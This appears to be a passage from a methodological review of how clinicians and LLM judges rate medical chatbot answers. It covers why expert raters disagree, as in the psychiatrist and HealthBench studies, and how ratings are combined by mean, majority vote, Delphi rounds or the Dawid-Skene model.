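Other studies have found much better agreement, and the form of the rubric seems to explain part of the difference. Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, in which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. The HealthBench criteria are specific to the case and need only a yes or no, such as whether the answer gives the right dose of a drug. With the Rwandan rubric, raters gave scores from 1 to 5 on broad qualities such as logical reasoning. A clinician who writes a detailed checklist has already done most of the judging, so the language model only has to look for the items.

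*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study by Diekmann and colleagues that fits this explanation. Open-source models and human annotators agreed on 68% to 99% of labels for narrow safety questions, such as whether an answer had left something out. However, these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

LLM judges do worse when the task calls for specialist knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked papers that language models had written for a Polish legal qualifying exam. It gave every paper a higher score than the examining committee did. Its assessments of style and language were close to the committee's, but it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had pointed out.

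How well an LLM judge agrees with medical experts can also depend on the language of the answers. *HealMed* (2026) had experts and an LLM judge score the same 45 answers in each of three languages. Their concordance, a form of correlation that also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than the other, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. With so few answers these figures are imprecise, but the gap between Thai and Japanese is large enough to take seriously. In Rwanda, three of the five judges agreed clearly less with the doctors when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, and one agreed more. A developer who has checked an LLM judge against English-speaking doctors therefore can't assume that it will work for patients who speak another language.

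*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends keeping physicians as the main reference and testing an LLM judge against them separately for each criterion. The Rwandan evidence supports this advice, since Claude matched the doctors on four criteria and a single overall figure would have hidden which four. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes LLM judges as a way to monitor far more outputs than clinicians could read, not as a replacement for clinicians' review. Even Claude, the most expensive of the five judges, cost only about 12 cents per answer, roughly a seventy-fifth of a doctor's fee.

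All of these comparisons treat the experts as the standard, but the experts may be wrong. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out the possibility that an LLM judge disagrees with a doctor because the judge is closer to the truth. Their standard for each answer was the agreed view of two fairly junior doctors. Checking a sample of the disputed answers against national guidelines would settle some cases, although many poorer countries have no comprehensive guidelines.

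## Why experts disagree about the same output

Experts with the same training and the same rubric can disagree about questions such as whether a chatbot should remind a distressed person that it isn't a doctor. They can't settle these questions by consulting guidelines, as they could a dispute about a drug dose.

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he has been drinking more and his wife is worried. One psychiatrist gives the reply a 4 out of 5 and another gives it a 2. The second psychiatrist may give low scores to everything. The two may read the criterion differently, or they may agree on its meaning but hold different professional values. For example, one may care most about preventing immediate harm and the other about getting the man to seek treatment. They may also be picturing different men, because the message leaves out his age, his health and how much he drinks. Or the second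 psychiatrist might have given a 3 on another day.

Each of these explanations predicts something different, but it takes the right data to tell them apart.

| Source of disagreement | What it predicts | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | One rater scores lower on almost every output and criterion | All raters score the same outputs on several criteria |
| Different readings of a criterion | The gap is confined to that criterion and shrinks when the wording improves | Raters explain the criterion in their own words, then score again with clearer wording |
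| Different professional values | The gap remains when raters agree on what the criterion means and what the output contains | Several raters of each outlook, who state their outlook before they start |
| Missing context | The gap shrinks when raters know more about the user | The same output, rated with and without the missing details |
| Inconsistency within one rater | A rater's second score differs from the first | The same rater scores the same output again, some weeks later |

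Most studies collect one score from each rater for each output. These scores show which raters are strict and on which criteria, but they can't separate the other causes of disagreement. The ICC can't separate them either.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) combined ratings with interviews to find out why psychiatrists disagree. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, producing 360 responses.

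Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, which Jafari and colleagues call factors. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each response. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Afterwards, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

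| Criterion | ICC for one rater | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
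| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These figures are low by any usual standard. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the criterion. The harm scores clustered near the safe end of the scale, which lowers an ICC, but this can't explain the low figures for criteria with more varied scores.

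Experts may also disagree because they have had too little practice. In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) had experts score 75 packages of instructions for medical research agents from 0 to 100. The ICC between the two sets of expert scores was 0.300, which the paper attributed to the lack of a calibration session. The psychiatrists had such a session and agreed no better. The two tasks are too different to conclude that calibration is useless, but one session evidently doesn't guarantee agreement.

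The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the mean distance of a response's three scores from their average. This was 0.598 points for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a mean distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a mean distance of 0.67. The psychiatrists disagreed much more about a few responses, including one by Grok-4 to a user with severe self-harm, for which the mean distance was 1.139.

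The abstract overstates this result by ranking suicide and self-harm above every other category, because responses about hallucinations had a slightly higher figure, 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ADHD had the lowest figure of the ten categories and suicide the second highest. A comparison between two categories near the extremes will look significant more often than the p-value suggests. The raters disagreed most about severe cases and least about moderate ones, so disagreement didn't rise steadily with severity. The result is still worrying because it gives no sign that experts agree more closely when a mistake could be fatal.

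### The boundaries criterion

Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92%. Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In the interviews, C explained that a response earned a high score only if it included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. C considered the reminder essential because a chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or whom else they can turn to. A was content if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

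A fault in the rubric could have produced much of this gap by itself, though Jafari and colleagues present the gap as a conflict of values that no rubric could settle. The rubric defined a 2 as having no disclaimer *and* overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, so no score fit a response that had no disclaimer but stayed within its role. C apparently scored such responses by the missing disclaimer, and A by the absence of overstepping. C's reading is arguably closer to the rubric's wording, since a 4 required a "clear role statement".

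Asking the psychiatrists three separate yes-or-no questions would have tested this: whether the response says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it recommends professional help where needed. They would probably have agreed on most of the answers. Any remaining dispute would have been about how much a missing disclaimer matters, which is a question of values.

The raters' disagreement on boundaries was also less dramatic than the statistics suggest. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC was positive, so the raters' scores tended, weakly, to rise and fall together. A large, constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. Similarly, C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

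The gaps between the three raters' averages account for about two-thirds of the variation in boundaries scores, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and score distributions. Without those gaps, the ICC would be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. That is still low, so C's strict standard explains why agreement was lowest on boundaries but not why the psychiatrists agreed poorly in general.

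### How principled the disagreement was

Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical philosophy. They describe A as putting safety first, B as concerned with whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and C as focused on cultural context. They argue that the disagreement is therefore principled rather than measurement error.

Their strongest evidence is that C's stated rule on boundaries matches C's scores. C was applying a standard deliberately, and a psychiatrist could reasonably defend either C's standard or A's. Overall strictness can't explain C's scores, because C gave the lowest average for empathy and boundaries but the highest for both harm criteria.

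Those harm scores don't fit the rest of the account, however. A 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so C, who averaged 4.73 and 4.78, was the rater who saw the *least* harm. (If C had used the scale backwards, those scores would mean that C thought nearly every response was likely to cause death or irreversible injury.) Jafari and colleagues misread their own scale when they wrote that C saw the responses as both the most harmful and the least adequate, which they took as a sign of a unified outlook. The harshest judge of harm was B, not A, the psychiatrist who put safety first.

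Scoring consistently differently from other raters does not prove that a rater is applying a principle, since a rater who misunderstood an instruction would do the same. Some of the scores suggest general impressions more than separate judgments. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, although one criterion concerns warmth and the other concerns the limits of the chatbot's role.

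After the ratings, interviewers asked the psychiatrists why their scores had differed from the others'. Professionals can usually give a good reason for a score when asked, whether or not that reason produced it. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it's also impossible to separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. A better test would recruit, say, ten psychiatrists of each outlook, have them state their outlook in advance, and check whether those who share one agree more closely with each other than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues do recommend that raters declare their outlook before they begin.

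They are sceptical of longer calibration because it might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. This is a danger if a group talks until its scores match. But the psychiatrists could have settled whether a 4 requires an explicit disclaimer without changing their clinical views, because that is a question about the rubric.

Missing context may have mattered as much as philosophy. B said that raters have to imagine the person receiving the response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The study could have tested this, because some of the imaginary users described their problem openly and others only hinted at it. If missing context causes disagreement, raters should have disagreed more about responses to the users who hinted. Jafari and colleagues break the disagreement down by condition, severity and model, but not by openness. They have released the ratings,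 so other researchers could run this comparison.

No psychiatrist scored the same response twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from each rater's own inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as an existence proof that needs replication with other panels. The three qualified psychiatrists disagreed badly even after training on a shared rubric, and on one criterion they knowingly applied different standards. But most of their disagreement may not have been principled, and a better rubric might have reduced it.

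### Physicians in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses a much larger set of ratings, from OpenAI's HealthBench. In it, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments, each on whether a response met one of 34 criteria. Most combinations of response and criterion, which the paper calls cases, were judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

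Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in these judgments to the physician, because some physicians said yes more often than others, and 15.8% to the criterion, because some criteria are easier to meet. The other 81.8% was unexplained. Differences in physicians' strictness therefore mattered very little, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. One unusual rater can dominate the results much more easily among three psychiatrists than among 186 physicians.

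They interpret the remainder as disagreement about particular cases plus inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the response. If every physician agrees that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two responses still goes into the remainder.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of the variation is disagreement of some kind and about 39% is agreed-upon differences between cases. Subtracting the published shares for physician and criterion divides the remaining variation into the same two parts.

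| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Physician's general leniency | 2.4% |
| Criterion, since some are easier to meet | 15.8% |
| Differences between responses that physicians agree on | about 23% |
| Disagreement about the particular case | about 59% |

The last figure includes some physicians' habitual readings of particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for these habits, it accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of all variation. That would leave about half of all variation as disagreement about the particular case.

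That half can't be divided any further, because each physician judged each case only once. Suppose one physician says that a reply about chest pain isn't urgent enough, and another says it is. They have a real difference of opinion if both would stick to their answers on rereading the reply, but if either might change sides, at least part of the disagreement is noise. The data look the same either way. Adding more physicians wouldn't help, because it would only show how evenly opinion was split.

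Experts' inconsistency with their own judgments could be a large part of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on research in which pathologists judged the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. The estimate is little more than a guess, since judging biopsies is very different from judging chatbot replies.

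There is better evidence linking disagreement to missing context. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself was uncertain, but in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the user's wording was ambiguous.

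Physicians did not split more often on the genuinely uncertain questions, which is some evidence against the view that experts disagree mainly because medicine allows several defensible answers. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the physicians may have been applying different criteria to the different kinds of conversation. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for the criteria about whether a response asked for more context. A stronger test would add the missing details to the same conversations and have physicians judge them again.

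### Whether narrower criteria remove disagreement

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the criteria leave them nothing to interpret. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 200 professional tasks, such as reading charts of staff movements between departments and producing a spreadsheet that ranks them. The tasks had an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria, which stated the expected value, the permitted margin or the required feature. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently marked the same output against these criteria without knowing which model had produced it. They were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria (Fleiss' kappa = 0.996).

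Singh and colleagues rightly say that such agreement is expected from objective, factual checks. Checking for a particular total in a particular cell doesn't depend on an expert's professional philosophy. The study also covered only the most heavily weighted criteria, which left out minor formatting checks. Even so, a kappa of 0.996 is remarkable, since a few careless mistakes would lower it.

Raters can disagree even when they mark yes-or-no criteria, as HealthBench shows, and even when the criteria are written for each case. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 yes-or-no criteria, many of them specific to that case. Two groups of physicians then marked the same responses by 11 models to 250 of the cases. Their agreement averaged 0.772 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and is 1 when agreement is perfect.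 Both groups marked about half of the criteria as met, so this equals a kappa of roughly 0.54. The physicians often split over responses that were broadly plausible but only implied something the criterion asked for, such as when to go to hospital, since even a narrow criterion can leave raters to decide whether implying it is enough.

Using fewer score levels is an easier way to raise agreement, but some of the gain is misleading. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which 15 clinicians scored outputs on four-point scales. Pairs of clinicians gave the same score 31–53% of the time, rising to 59–80% when the researchers merged the scores into broader categories. Part of that rise is chance agreement, and the merged scores no longer show the distinctions the clinicians had disagreed on.

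Precise criteria settle some disagreements. If a rubric gives the correct total, raters don't have to argue about whether the spreadsheet is accurate. But someone still has to choose the criteria. In MKA, one expert wrote each task's rubric and gave every criterion a weight from 1 to 5. The three experts who later marked the outputs had no say in either, so their kappa of 0.996 does not show whether they would have chosen the same criteria or weights.

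Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. Busy physicians write short answers, as the general practitioners in Rwanda did, and that surely explains part of the shortfall. But it also means that practising physicians didn't mention most of what was on the list. Another author could reasonably have chosen 30 rather different criteria, just as the dietitians and lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote different criteria for the same task.

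For questions such as the psychiatrists' boundaries criterion, narrower wording would therefore move much of the disagreement into the choice of criteria. A and C would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI, but they would disagree on whether the rubric should include that question and how many points it should be worth. This would still be an improvement, because the dispute would be visible before scoring began instead of being hidden in C's 332 scores of 2.

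Researchers could measure how much disagreement moves in this way by having two experts independently write rubrics for the same task and other raters apply both rubrics to the same outputs. If the two rubrics ranked the AI systems differently, high agreement among raters using the same rubric would be little reassurance. Having a second expert review the first one's rubric, as Singh and colleagues did, is a weaker check, because a reviewer will notice a wrong item more easily than a missing one.

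## How many ratings are combined into a consensus

Researchers combine different scores for the same answer into one verdict so that a hospital can act on it. The verdict can depend on how they combine the scores.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Scores | One score, often between two levels of the rubric | Raters' errors point in different directions |
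| Median | Scores | The middle score | An outlying rater is mistaken |
| Majority vote | Labels or choices | The most common label | Raters are right more often than wrong, and err independently |
| Discussion or Delphi rounds | Scores and the reasons for them | A score the group accepts | People change their scores because they have heard better reasons |
| Dawid-Skene model | Labels from three or more raters on many outputs | A probability for each label, and each rater's error rates | Every output has one true label, and raters err independently |

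### Means, medians and the most common score

A mean uses every score, but it treats each step on the scale as equally large. On the four-level scale that Banke and colleagues gave their hip surgeons, a 1 is an excellent answer, a 2 needs a small addition, a 3 is incomplete, and a 4 could harm a patient, so the step from 3 to 4 matters more than the step from 1 to 2. An answer with four 1s and four 4s has the same mean, 2.5, as an answer with four 2s and four 3s, but half the panel thinks the first answer could harm a patient and nobody thinks the second could.

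The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, so one extreme score hardly moves it. Suppose five clinicians score an answer's safety as 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, where 4 is safest. The mean is 3.4 and the median is 4. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the 1 was a slip or whether the fifth clinician was the only one to notice a dangerous dose. The median is the better summary if it was a slip, but if the clinician did notice a dangerous dose, the median discards the most important score.

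Banke and colleagues used the most common score as the final grade. If no score was clearly the most common, the surgeons discussed the answer, and if they still disagreed, it got the worse of the disputed grades. Three of the 15 answers had a mean score of 2.3, but two got a final grade of 2 and the third, about how long a patient's leg can safely stay under traction, got a 3. The means alone would make these three answers look equally good. The final grades lose information too. Banke and colleagues had safety concerns about one of the two answers graded 2 ("satisfactory"), which was about preventing blood clots.

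### When more votes help

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. For three raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

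p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability p = 0.7, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). At p = 0.4 the majority is right 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than a single rater's 40%.

| Each rater is right | One rater | Three | Five | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
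| 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Professionals who do well overall can still be wrong more than half the time on particular kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats this as a basic difficulty for Condorcet's argument, and attributes it to cases where the evidence is misleading.

Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the answers and 40% of the time on the rest, which contain plausible mistakes. Each rater is right 70% of the time on average. A majority of three is then right on 76.0% of answers and a majority of eleven on 80.3%, compared with 78.4% and 92.2% if raters were right 70% of the time on every answer. Adding more raters after that would lower accuracy towards 75%, because a very large panel would get nearly all the easy answers right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

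Condorcet's theorem also requires that one of the options is correct, as when raters vote on whether a chatbot gave the right dose. When psychiatrists hold incompatible standards for what a chatbot should do for its users, as in the study of 360 responses, a vote only shows which standard had more supporters on the panel.

### Errors that raters share

Having raters work alone stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who vote in secret still share things such as the evidence they see, the concepts and methods they learned, and the conditions they work in. Three physicians from one clinic share much of this.

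The cost is easy to calculate for a mean. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's errors and ρ the correlation between any two raters' errors. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² for the raters individually plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More raters shrink only the second term. Setting this expression equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent raters, shows how many independent raters the panel is worth:

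m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.3, the average of ten raters is only as accurate as the average of 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones, and no number of raters can match more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If one rater's errors have a standard deviation of one point, averaging ten independent raters reduces it to 0.32 points. Averaging ten correlated raters reduces it only to 0.61, and no panel, however large, can reduce it below 0.55. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

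The best recent measurements come from panels of LLM judges, because researchers can cheaply run many of them on items with known answers.

| Source | Judges | Correlation between errors | Independent judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent judgments would have been.

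Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. A hospital would likewise probably gain more from a second physician who trained elsewhere than from another colleague in the same department. However, the *SynthAVE* figures are for language models, and clinicians' errors may correlate more or less strongly. Measuring this correlation would require outputs whose correct grades are known independently of the clinicians' ratings.

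Ignoring the correlation can also make a weak result statistically significant. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example with ten LLM judges and 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, while treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. The Melbourne study of sexual health chatbots made the same mistake by counting three physicians' verdicts on each answer as three cases.

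### Why a shared bias survives averaging

Each score can be broken down into the output's true quality, a bias all the raters share, and the rater's own error. Averaging reduces only the individual errors. If every rater gives an extra point to answers that sound confident, a confident answer worth 2 will average around 3, whether ten raters score it or a thousand.

The raters will also agree closely, because they all make the same mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that if two people choose between two labels and are always wrong, they agree perfectly, even after correction for chance.

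A bias that raises every output's rating equally doesn't change the ranking, but too many outputs will pass a fixed threshold. A bias towards some outputs, such as long ones, also distorts the ranking. It can even increase the ICC, because the formula treats any difference raters agree on as a true difference between outputs.

This explains an apparent contradiction with the Spearman-Brown formula, in which the reliability of an average approaches 1 as raters are added. Reliability here means how closely the average would match the average from another panel of the same kind. If both panels share a bias, their averages can match almost perfectly and both be wrong.

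### Discussion and Delphi rounds

Unlike a formula for combining ratings, discussion lets a rater tell the others about something they missed. If only one nurse out of five notices that a chatbot gave an adult dose for a child, she loses a vote four to one, but in a meeting she can point to the dose and the others can check it.

Latt and colleagues used a common procedure for the Melbourne chatbots. Three physicians independently scored each answer. The researchers then merged the scores into two categories, counting "correct" and "mostly correct" as correct, and "partially correct" and "incorrect" as incorrect. When the physicians split two to one on these categories, they met and worked towards a joint verdict, so a difference between "correct" and "mostly correct" did not prompt a meeting.

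Answers on which all three physicians made the same mistake were not discussed. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong on 2.7% of answers, and raters who tend to make the same mistakes will all be wrong more often. Discussing a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would catch some of these mistakes.

In a Delphi process, the participants usually don't meet. Between rounds of scoring, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the group's scores and reasons, without names. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior consultant to dominate, but participants still see where the majority stands, and some will move towards it because they're tired or unsure.

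Both methods assume that people change their scores because they have heard a better argument. But scores can also converge because people conform, so convergence can't confirm the assumption. Researchers could test it by including some answers whose correct grade they know and keeping the first-round scores. If accuracy on those answers rises between rounds, the discussion is working, but if only agreement rises, the participants are probably conforming.

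### The Dawid-Skene model

Voting gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate how often each rater errs, and in which direction, without knowing any correct answers. Their model is still the standard one for combining labels.

The input is a list of who gave which label to which output. The computer starts by guessing the true label for each output, usually the one most raters chose. Treating these guesses as correct, it works out how common each label is and how often each rater confuses one label with another. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every output, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

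An example by Passonneau and Carpenter shows how the model can overrule a majority. Applied to safety labels, it supposes that 20% of answers are unsafe and that three raters have these error rates:

| | Says "unsafe" when the answer is unsafe | Says "unsafe" when the answer is safe | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

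The model multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the chance of getting these three labels from it:

Unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters called it unsafe. It is this low because the first two raters often raise false alarms and the third rarely misses an unsafe answer. A cautious hospital might still hold back an answer with an 11% chance of being unsafe, so a probability is more useful to it than just a label.

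Raters' error rates can be estimated without correct answers, from the pattern of agreement among the raters. Three raters choosing between two labels can produce eight combinations, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are how common unsafe answers are and two error rates for each rater. Two raters would give only three numbers for five unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative raters are enough if their errors are independent, but warns that the calculation can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

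The model also needs a lot of data. According to *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), it requires (J × K + 1) × (K − 1) estimates for J raters and K labels. The eight hip surgeons used four grades, which means 99 estimates, but they supplied only 120 ratings. Most clinical studies of chatbots are too small for the full model, but simpler versions exist. One assumes that raters resemble each other, so it needs less data from each.

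Dawid and Skene's own data were more suitable. Five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them graded every patient three times. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model and found almost no uncertainty about the grades of 40 patients. For one of the other five, the model gave a probability of 39% to grade 1 and 61% to grade 2, whereas a majority vote would have produced a single grade with no indication of this uncertainty.

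The Dawid-Skene model improves most on majority voting when some raters are very bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five raters per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and the Dawid-Skene model recovered 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, the model's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. A panel of trained clinicians is probably closer to the second case.

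### Where the Dawid-Skene model goes wrong

The model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, so it counts a mistake shared by two raters as two separate pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three LLM judges, two of them trained on similar data, where this assumption leads to the wrong label even with the correct error rates for every judge. A bias shared by most of the panel is worse, because the model will rate the biased majority as accurate and the few unbiased raters as poor.

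It also assumes that a judge is equally accurate on easy and hard outputs with the same true label. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adds a difficulty level for each output but still assumes that each output has one correct label.

That last assumption is the most doubtful one for many judgments of AI behaviour. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the model to two sets of safety ratings in which people had often disagreed. The model gave its chosen label a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other, because it treated minority views as a sign of incompetence. It would probably treat the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries the same way, since it can't distinguish a deliberate standard from careless repetition of one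 score and gives little weight to either.

### Stable comparisons from unstable scores

Raters may not need to agree on scores if researchers only want to know which of two systems is better. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared a system based on GPT-5 with 17 practising audiologists. In each of 58 cases, the system and one of the audiologists separately consulted with the same simulated patient by text, in Chinese or English. Two of four blinded audiologists then scored each consultation on a 21-item rubric, and Li and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores.

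Agreement on the overall scores was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the mean of two. Even so, the AI had the higher average score in all 58 cases, and all four raters favoured it. Its overall mean was 4.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.96 for the other consultations. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons, lower in five and equal in three.

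These results are compatible because a strict rater who takes a point off everything lowers the AI's and the audiologists' scores equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The raters' remaining disagreement was small compared with that difference.

That gap also helped to raise the ICC, because Li and colleagues calculated it over the AI and human consultations together. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that the difference between the AI and the humans accounts for about 60% of the variation in the consultations' average scores. The raters may have agreed much less about which of two human consultations was better, so the 0.57 is not a reliable guide to how well one audiologist could pick out the AI's weaker consultations.

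The direction of the gap was much more stable than its size, which ranged from 0.64 points for one rater to 2.34 for another, who scored only Chinese consultations. Excluding that rater reduced the gap in the Chinese cases from 1.75 to about 1.3.

The study is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one eccentric rater. It is weaker evidence that the AI gives better care, because all four raters used the rubric that Li and colleagues had used to build the system. During development, another language model scored practice consultations on the same 21 items, and software turned that model's feedback into 19 rules for the AI. The human audiologists had neither the rubric nor any such rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and that blinding doesn't remove it. The largest gain, 1.92 points, was on an item that covers written plans and practical aids, which a text-based system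 can easily learn to supply.

Some of the 19 rules were also medically questionable. One barred the system from referring a patient urgently again if a specialist had already assessed a sudden symptom, with no exception for symptoms that got worse. Li and colleagues write that clinicians would have to revise such rules before the system was used with real patients. The system won every case with these rules in place, so either the cases seldom triggered them or the rubric didn't penalise the results enough. Even if the raters had agreed perfectly, the study couldn't have shown whether patients would be better off. That would take real consultations and a record of patients' outcomes.

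### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Researchers can publish how many raters chose each score instead of forcing a consensus. This distinguishes an answer that every rater considers mediocre from one that half consider excellent and half consider dangerous. It also lets people who use the data later apply their own standards. For example, if the data include each rater's outlook, a clinic that requires chatbots to remind users they aren't professionals could rely on the raters who also think this reminder is necessary.

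The distribution of ratings still doesn't explain why the psychiatrists disagreed, and it depends on who was on the panel. If researchers had recruited more psychiatrists with the minority's outlook, their view could have been the majority.

It also takes more raters to estimate the distribution of opinion reliably than to identify the majority view. With three raters, the share who give a particular rating can only be zero, one-third, two-thirds or all. If 30% of all clinicians would call an answer unsafe, the share in a random panel of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and it takes 50 raters to reduce this to about 6. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* found a similar need in training models to predict raters' disagreement. On a measure of how well the models could tell disputed items from settled ones, three labels per item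 gave about 51% of the full benefit, 20 gave 89%, and 50 gave 98%. At the $9.17 per rating paid to the Rwandan doctors, 50 ratings of a single answer would cost about $460.

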